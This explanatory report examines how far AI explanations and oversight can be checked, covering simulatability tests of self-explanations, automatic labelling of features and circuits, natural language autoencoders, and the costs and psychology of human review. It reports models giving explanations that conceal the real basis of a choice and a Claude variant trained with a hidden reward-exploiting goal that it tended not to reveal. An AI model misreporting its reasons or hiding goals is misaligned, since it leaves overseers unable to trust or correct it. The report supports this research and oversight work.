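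The researchers used seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each question had two possible answers. For each dataset, they took 1,000 pairs of questions that differed in at most two features, such as age and chest pain. Both questions in a pair came from real records, except in the moral dilemmas, which the researchers prepared separately. Using real records avoids the odd combinations of features that can arise when researchers invent cases.

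The test has four steps:

1. The model answers the first question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer and the second question, and predicts how the first model will answer the second question.
3. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

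Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them. The NSG is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanations removed about 27% of the errors. If accuracy had instead risen from 90% to 98%, the same 8-point gain would have removed 80% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse. NSG measures only the net change, so in 1,000 predictions, an 8-point gain could come from explanations that corrected 100 errors and introduced 20.

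Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models in the study, which included models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Averaged over all the models, the NSG was 43% for the diabetes questions and only 6% for the moral dilemmas.

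Some of the remaining errors came from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could help anyone predict. The researchers had two models answer the questions many times and calculated that the best NSG any predictor could have achieved was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual NSG was about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Anyone who believed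 the explanation would expect the model to continue again, but it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

The two choices together suggest that the model favoured saving women, a preference its explanation didn't mention. One pair of answers can't prove this, since a model that chose at random would do the same a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a checker who saw only the first dilemma would have no reason to doubt the explanation given for it.

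### What better predictions can establish

The predictors in this study were language models. People may learn less from the same explanations or trust the misleading ones more. Mayne and colleagues also tested only questions with two possible answers, mostly about short lists of facts. Nobody yet knows how to extend the measure to free text. For example, it is unclear what would count as correctly predicting a page of legal advice.

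Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that a predictor may also do well on familiar yes-or-no questions because of its knowledge of the subject, without learning anything about the model. If both the predictor and the model have learned that heart disease becomes more common with age, the predictor can often guess the model's answer. The NSG partly corrects for this by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, but an explanation could still raise accuracy just by reminding the predictor of the relevant medicine.

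To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much as a model's own, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

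Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Even the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning first, showed the advantage. But the replacement explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the original gain, and the models that wrote them had no information about the first model except its answer to that question. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require self-knowledge. The rest might not either, because a model that explains its answer may be assessing the case again with the same learned associations that produced the answer.

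An explanation can also help people predict a model's decisions while giving the wrong cause. Suppose the bank's model refuses all 100 applicants from one postcode, 95 of whom have debts above the bank's limit. Its explanations mention only debt. Someone who believes them will predict 95 of the 100 decisions correctly and be wrong about the five people whom the model refused because of where they live. Checking the explanations is meant to catch cases like those five, but they barely affect the average. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough when safety requires a worst-case guarantee. Their questions also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not hold where models have one.

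### Whether self-explanations can be tested at all

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and observe the output, which relies on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020.

The first assumption is that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Language models complicate this because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. The second is that similar inputs produce similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a change in the answer may not come from the factor the researchers meant to test. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each contributes independently.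 But a model may rely on what it learned in training, and models sometimes still judge whether a review is positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion.

Supporters of self-explanations can answer much of this with Mayne and colleagues' results. Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside simulatability, the ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanations, in a footnote, so their objections don't directly address that test. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness for two models and found that it explained less than half of the shortfall. They reached the same conclusions when they varied the wording of the prompts. They also mostly used real records, sometimes changing two features at once. These results show that researchers can measure whether a model's explanations carry information about its behaviour, though they don't show that any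 particular explanation is faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for example, could treat a model's explanation as an argument for a diagnosis and weigh it against the evidence, without assuming that it is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its conclusion. But they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Faithfulness matters less to a doctor who can check the argument for one patient than to a hospital that wants to know how the model will handle the next thousand cases.

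The hospital could treat the explanation as a set of predictions and test them on the model. Kim and colleagues built a system that does this for programs trained to play a survival game. According to one draft explanation, a program had made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron. The system could remove the iron from the game and see whether the program still made the pickaxe. It dropped or rewrote claims that failed these tests. Predictions based on the resulting explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best existing method and 18% when a language model reconsidered its draft without running any tests. Kim and colleagues used only 41 game scenarios, and the programs they explained were not language models.

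The bank could test its own model in a similar way, but it would need many applications. If the postcode decides 5% of cases, changing it on 20 randomly chosen applications has only a 64% chance of changing at least one decision. The bank would need 59 applications for a 95% chance. It would also have to run the unchanged applications several times, because some decisions might change at random. And it would have to think of testing the postcode, since the model's explanations mention only debt.

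## Explanations drawn from inside the model

The bank can test whether postcodes affect its model's decisions only if someone thinks to change the postcode. An internal explanation could in principle reveal the postcode's influence before anyone suspected it. Researchers who have a copy of the model can read every parameter and record every number it computes while producing an answer, but they can't tell from those numbers alone why the model refused an applicant.

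Singh, Inala and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) that the size of language models made it "infeasible for a human to inspect or even comprehend the units". They were referring to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one parameter a second, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 390,000 years to read them all. Singh and colleagues added that outsiders can reach many models only through an online service, which hides the parameters.

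Since then, language models have taken over much of the inspection. They can cheaply label millions of a model's parts and roughly describe how some of those parts combine to produce an answer. Internal explanations are now much easier to get, but people still have to determine whether they are accurate.

### Parts without a single meaning

A model contains layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. A parameter of −0.03 between two neurons means that activity in one slightly reduces activity in the other. This helps explain the model's behavior only if someone knows what both neurons respond to.

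Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. One feature might be active mainly on mentions of Texas.

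Features are often easier to understand than neurons, but nothing guarantees it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding the activations from a small number of features, whether or not those features mean anything to people. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active on Michael Jordan's name but responded even more strongly to the word "synergy".

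Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours, or 250 working years, to label them all. A minute might be enough for a feature that responds to a single word, but the more abstract features in the middle of a model take longer.

### How automatic labelling works

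Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Later methods mostly follow the same four steps:

1. A program runs the model on a large collection of text and saves the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. A language model reads these excerpts and proposes a label, such as "years".
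3. A language model sees the label and some test excerpts, without the neuron's real activity, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more.

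Labelling features now costs much less. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 in fees for an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same price per feature, 30 million labels would cost $26,000. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips the collection of excerpts. It trains a language model to write a label from the feature's direction, the list of numbers that specifies what the feature contributes to the activity of the model being studied.

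### How a label can mislead

A label that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit the rest. Suppose a feature is most active on "Texas" but also responds, more weakly, to every other southern state. If the ten excerpts that activate it most strongly all mention Texas, the language model will probably label the feature "Texas". A test that uses only the strongest excerpts and some random ones will give this label a high score, even though the label is wrong for most of the text that activates the feature.

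*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a broader procedure, in which the language model that writes a feature's label sees up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's activations, from weakest to strongest. The test uses separate articles and includes passages where a similar feature is active but this one is not.

Labels can also be ambiguous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. A person and a scoring model could interpret it differently and predict different activity.

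A small test can miss serious errors. Bills and colleagues' scores came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with very strong activations and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but only an excerpt containing "2001" would show this. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of finding one among the five random excerpts is

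1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences they wrote to contain what each label described and text they collected on which the neurons were active. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active. One neuron, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and also in a sentence about revamping a website. Among these 300 labels, a higher original score did not mean a better result on the new test.

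A flaw in a test can make its scores hard to interpret. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such a flaw in a method in current use, in which a language model reads a label and a set of passages with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored test runs for 500 GPT-2 features. The language models had a balanced accuracy of 84% (the average of their accuracy on passages that fit and passages that don't). A simple rule that counted the marks, without using the label, reached 97%.

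The rule worked because the software that built the tests had put an average of 3.6 marks on passages that didn't fit and 1.9 on those that did. Chen had built the expected number of marks on the passages that didn't fit into the rule. But another rule, fixed in advance without this information, scored 90% on 500 new features, compared with 84% for the language models.

Chen found no sign that the language models used the number of marks, so the flaw doesn't prove that their scores are wrong, but it does make a score of 84% weak evidence that a label is accurate. Swapping the labels between features gives a better check. On ordinary passages, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when given the right labels and 0.01 when given the wrong ones. The labels therefore contained some information but left most of the activity unpredicted.

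A label that predicts a feature's activity well may still reveal little about what the model has learned. Chen cites studies by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues in which features from models with random parameters, or features with random directions, scored close to features from trained models.

### Tracing one answer

A label describes when a feature is active, but the bank needs to know how that activity affects a decision. To find out, researchers trace circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues first built a replacement model, in which features take the place of the original neurons. They then ran a prompt through it, calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others, and removed the features with little influence on the answer. Finally, they labelled the remaining features and grouped similar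 ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main influences on one output token.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have both combined two facts and used a direct association.

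Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding such a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt took three hours, each success would take 12 hours of work. Each token had an average of 235 active features, so a prompt of 20 tokens would involve about 4,700 before the researchers removed the less important ones.

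Anthropic acknowledged that, even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Anthropic gave no single figure for how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for, but Ameisen and colleagues reported several partial measures. Haiku's features had an error of about 22% in reproducing the activity they were meant to replace. For a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time, in a test that excluded the easiest tokens and those the original model got wrong.

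When the researchers study a prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. But nobody can interpret these corrections, and the replacement may still reach the same output in a different way. The graphs also show information moving from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

Simplifying a graph loses more detail. Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness, roughly the share of the influence on the graph's important features that comes from other features and words in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 parts, 0.70 for one with 55 parts (the usual setting), and 0.58 for one with 27.

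### Cheaper circuits

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that people labeled features more reliably than automatic methods did, and that no automatic method could group features well enough for their purposes. Several teams have since automated this work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, and *ADAG* (2026) has a language model interpret a circuit and check the interpretation.

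In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method. They give GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and ask it to sort the features into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one, while a researcher would need one to two hours to do the same work. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones on one test and better on another, though language models did the scoring.

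The automation can also search for circuits worth a person's attention. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another model pick the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, the prompt described a highway that follows "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active, although the prompt didn't mention water. When the researchers let the model write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

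These results come from a model with about 2 billion parameters and fairly simple prompts. On arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to show how the model did its calculations. The method also makes people rely more on language models to describe what they are looking at.

### Models that explain and score other models

If a label needs checking because a language model wrote it, so does a language model's score of that label. A third model could check the scorer, but then someone would have to check the third model. Unchecked scores could let many errors through. Suppose that 10% of 30 million labels are wrong, and that the scorer approves 95% of the accurate labels and 30% of the wrong ones. It would approve 900,000 wrong labels. To measure that 30% rate, researchers would need labels they already knew to be wrong.

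Singh and colleagues warned that a model may score its own output too generously. Using a different model to do the scoring helps to some extent. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different developers write labels and test each other's. This doesn't help with errors that both models make on the same items.

Comparing predictions with a feature's measured activity doesn't fully end the regress, because a model still has to turn the label into predictions, and it may use the words differently from a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that shows how large that difference can be. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns the activations at a single point in a text into a short English description, and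 the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can get a high reconstruction score without being true. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries written by Claude, which helps keep the descriptions readable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compares a normal version with one that started from false statements instead of these summaries, both trained for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The version that started from false statements scored 0.68, almost the same as the normal version's 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were false.

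One possible reason is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may carry much of the information needed to rebuild the activations. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its subject.

Even the normal version made mostly false claims, and the share that were true fell from 21% to 7.6% during training on reconstruction. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, as were 28% of its claims about people and other named things and 24% of its claims about details. The experiment with false statements used an old model and less training data than Anthropic did, so the gap may be smaller for newer models. Another Claude model judged which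 claims were true, so the regress also applies to this experiment. A person can check those judgements by reading the text, but can't check a claim about what the model believes that way.

### Changing a part and observing the effect

Researchers can escape the regress by using an explanation to predict what will happen if they change part of the model, because they can check the prediction without a language model. If the features labelled "Texas" represent the state in the Dallas question, replacing them with features for California should change the answer to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues made this swap using California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effect, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the result.

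The result can also be partly wrong. While a model was adding 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed its features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph identified features that affect the last digit but did not fully capture how they affect it.

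Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's neuron labels in a similar way and found that even high-scoring labels were a poor guide to what the neurons did. As an illustration, they imagine giving a model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replacing some activations with those from the same prompt about 2000. If the replaced neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. Their tests on GPT-2 used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming a country's capital. In most of these tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but less than neurons chosen directly from their activity.

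The automatic groups did better. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made it more likely. Šekrst and Geld argue that explanations based on interventions don't scale because each one takes so much human work. Patel and colleagues' results suggest that researchers can automate some of that work, at least for simple questions whose intermediate step they already know.

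An intervention shows that a part of the model affects the answer, but it doesn't prove that the part's label is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions sometimes stated that Claude suspected it was being tested. These statements became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that the same change would have occurred if the activity merely tracked artificial wording or formatting. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need a case where their predictions differ, such as a realistic test with unusual formatting.

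A failed intervention can also be ambiguous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the rabbit to a mouse. They used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activity, but the rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. The plan may have been spread over other parts of the model. Similarly, if the bank suppressed a feature labelled "postcode" and the refusals stayed the same, the model might still be using the postcode through other features.

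### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also test their methods on a model whose behaviour they have chosen. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but researchers found features related to those biases in its internal activity.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of the misbehavior more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. An agent could still have given a convincing but false account, but the researchers could check its conclusions because they already knew the right answer.

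Deliberately training a behaviour into a model gives researchers the ground truth that they lack for an ordinary model. The results may not carry over to ordinary models, though, because planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop by accident. If a method found eight out of ten planted behaviours, that would not show that it would find 80% of the problems in an ordinary model.

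Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find the cause of one accidental problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had come to treat the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The developer's staff could confirm the cause by reading those examples. An outsider without access to the training data could not have done so, even with the same descriptions.

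## More output than people can read

The Russian replies were easy to notice, so Anthropic could look for their cause. Many wrong answers look just like right ones, and a heavily used model produces far more of both than its users can read. People can check a sample and calculate how much they can learn from it.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a share *p* of a model's outputs is wrong, and a checker notices an error with probability *s*. A check of one random output then finds an error with probability *ps* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

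1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3 ÷ (*ps*). The table compares a perfect checker with one who notices 44% of errors, as Dong and colleagues' experts did when they checked an AI's ratings. Each check takes three minutes.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Perfect checker | Checker who notices 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 checks, 15 hours | 680 checks, 34 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 checks, 150 hours | 6,800 checks, 340 hours |
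| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 checks, 1,500 hours | 68,000 checks, 3,400 hours |

At one error in 10,000, the perfect checker needs about nine months of full-time work and the other checker about 20 months. Each can expect to find only about three errors. If the model has produced 10 million outputs, roughly 997 of its 1,000 errors remain. Checking a random sample can therefore show roughly how often a model is wrong, but it removes hardly any of the errors.

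The checker will also raise false alarms. If it raised them at the same 10% rate as Dong and colleagues' experts, 68,000 checks would produce about 6,800 false alarms along with the three real errors, and someone would have to recheck them all.

The formula treats *s* as the same for every error. If the model and the loan officer both misread a badly printed $1,800 as $800, *s* is zero for that error, and a larger sample won't help.

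### Choosing which outputs to check

Checkers can save a lot of time if they know where errors are likely. Suppose a flag marks 5% of the outputs, and these contain 80% of the errors. The error rate among flagged outputs is then 16 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. The checker who notices 44% of errors then needs about 4,300 checks instead of 68,000.

This works only if somebody already knows what tends to go wrong. The other 20% of the errors lie among the unflagged outputs, where the same checker would need about 320,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. A new kind of error that nobody thought to flag would be there too.

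*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of a US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewers who looked only at flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. When reviewers also checked some unflagged cases through ordinary review, 27 reached it. When the AI flagged fewer of the detectable errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review made up for much of what the flags missed, so there is good reason to keep some random checks alongside targeted ones.

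How well a system's errors can be singled out may matter as much as how many it makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work, while the other needed review of 29.6%.

### More errors from better models

A more accurate model makes fewer errors per output, but people may also use it more. If output triples while the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). The number of errors that people accept can rise even faster, since the same staff now read a smaller share of the output.

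The bank from the first section shows how. Its officer had time to examine 600 decisions and caught 70% of the errors in them. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that makes half as many errors per decision, then uses it for three times as many decisions:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 150 |
| Errors the officer catches | 42 | 21 |
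| Errors the bank accepts | 58 | 129 |

The bank now accepts more than twice as many errors as before, but its officer catches half as many. A manager who counted only the errors caught would conclude that things had improved. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) similarly argues that institutions in general respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors grow with volume.

The share of decisions that are wrong but accepted still fell, from 5.8% to 4.3%. If people would otherwise have made the extra 2,000 decisions themselves and got more of them wrong, the new model does less harm overall. Naito argues that the absolute number of accepted errors matters more where a single error can cause severe or irreversible harm.

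Naito's main concern is fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent examination and peer review, because the reviewers there can't control the volume. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Extra reviewers buy less time than one might expect. If an office has twice the staff it needs and its workload grows by 30% a year, it runs out of spare capacity after

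ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Real workloads may not grow so steadily, and Naito hasn't fitted the model to an actual office. Naito cites better evidence for what happens when reviewers run short of time, from research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

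### Why people miss rare errors

A checker is also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The shifts were largest in small studies, so the true average may be lower. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

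A change in bias alone can greatly affect how many errors a reviewer misses. The bank's officer misses 30% of errors and rejects 5% of correct decisions. If the same officer became lenient enough to reject only 1% of correct decisions, signal detection theory predicts that the miss rate would rise to about 56%.

Some leniency makes sense when errors are rare. If 10,000 files contain one error, the original officer would reject about 500 correct decisions and still have a 30% chance of missing the error. An officer who accepted every decision would make only one mistake, though it might be serious.

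Boredom may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of target rarity on misses. Shorter shifts might therefore help a bored checker but wouldn't necessarily change the bias of an attentive one.

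Adding checkers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting corrects errors only when most of the voters are right.

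The bank could instead recheck a file whenever any of seven checkers objected. But if each checker rejected 10% of correct decisions, independently of the others, 52% of correct decisions would draw at least one objection.

Finding a mistake in a legal answer takes more than spotting a shape, so the effect may differ in size for text. If text shows a similar effect, the 44% detection rate in the table above is too optimistic for errors as rare as one in 10,000, because planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores that counted in Dong and colleagues' study.

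### Paying people to stay alert

An employer could try to overcome reviewers' leniency and boredom by paying them for accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that this gets more expensive as the AI improves.

Suppose the bank pays its officer a bonus for every decision that turns out to be correct. Checking a file takes three minutes, which the officer values at $1.50. The check affects the bonus only if the model is wrong and the officer notices. With a model that errs on 10% of files and an officer who catches 70% of errors, that happens 7% of the time. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least

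$1.50 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70) ≈ $21

for each correct decision. If the model errs on only one file in 1,000, the bonus has to be about $2,100. An officer who never checks would collect it 99.9% of the time.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's error rate. More complicated pay rules may slow this growth, but the cost still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. Spot checks don't avoid the problem, because the officer's effort still matters only when the model is wrong.

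The proof assumes that workers weigh only pay against effort. Many people also care about doing their job well or fear being sued, so some may still check a reliable model's output. The result still means that an employer can't count on accuracy bonuses to make them do it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a known share of the items and paying for each planted error caught. If the bank plants an error in 5% of its files, a bonus of about $43 is enough, because an officer who catches 70% of the planted errors then earns an average of $1.50 a file, regardless of how accurate the model is. The bank can also use the number of planted errors the officer misses to estimate *s* for the sampling formula.

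The planted errors have to resemble the model's own mistakes, or officers will learn to spot them without checking the rest. The bank also has to correct the planted errors before it sends out any decisions.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted items reduce the low-prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. People missed fewer of them when the share of cancerous cells in a separate set of images, on which they received feedback, was raised from 20% to 50%. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

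Wharton suggests that some organisations may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters whose AI was right only 75% of the time were more alert and critical. But a worse AI makes more errors, so using one helps only if people's extra attention catches more errors than the AI adds.

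### When checking stops paying

Sometimes it makes sense not to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who receives a draft from an AI. The draft has a defect with probability *q*, and finding a defect takes κ minutes on average. A defect that the worker finds takes *R* minutes to repair, while one the worker doesn't find takes up *c* minutes of someone's time later.

The first minute of checking finds a defect with probability of about *q*/κ and saves *c* − *R* minutes if it does. It is therefore worth spending only if

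*q* > κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If checking an answer takes five minutes, repairing a defect takes ten, and missing one wastes ten hours, then catching a defect saves 590 minutes. Checking therefore takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

Above the threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to reduce the share of defective drafts that slip through to 0.85%. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the worker checks for less time and lets through as many defects as before, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. A tool that made defects easier to find would reduce κ, and so let fewer through. The result that the share stays at exactly 0.85% depends on how quickly checking is assumed to find defects, and Lijo finds that it fails under other plausible assumptions.

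Workers seldom know the true error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, they would have to check 352 drafts perfectly and find no defects. If they trust the model ten times more than they should, but it errs often enough that they still check a little, they spend about 12 fewer minutes on each draft. When the harm from the extra missed defects is also counted in minutes, they lose 33.5 minutes a draft overall.

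Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked figures in short business briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Nobody has repeated this experiment with people.

In Lijo's model the worker counts the full cost of a missed defect, including the part that falls on others. A company may not. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which gives four zones:

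| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

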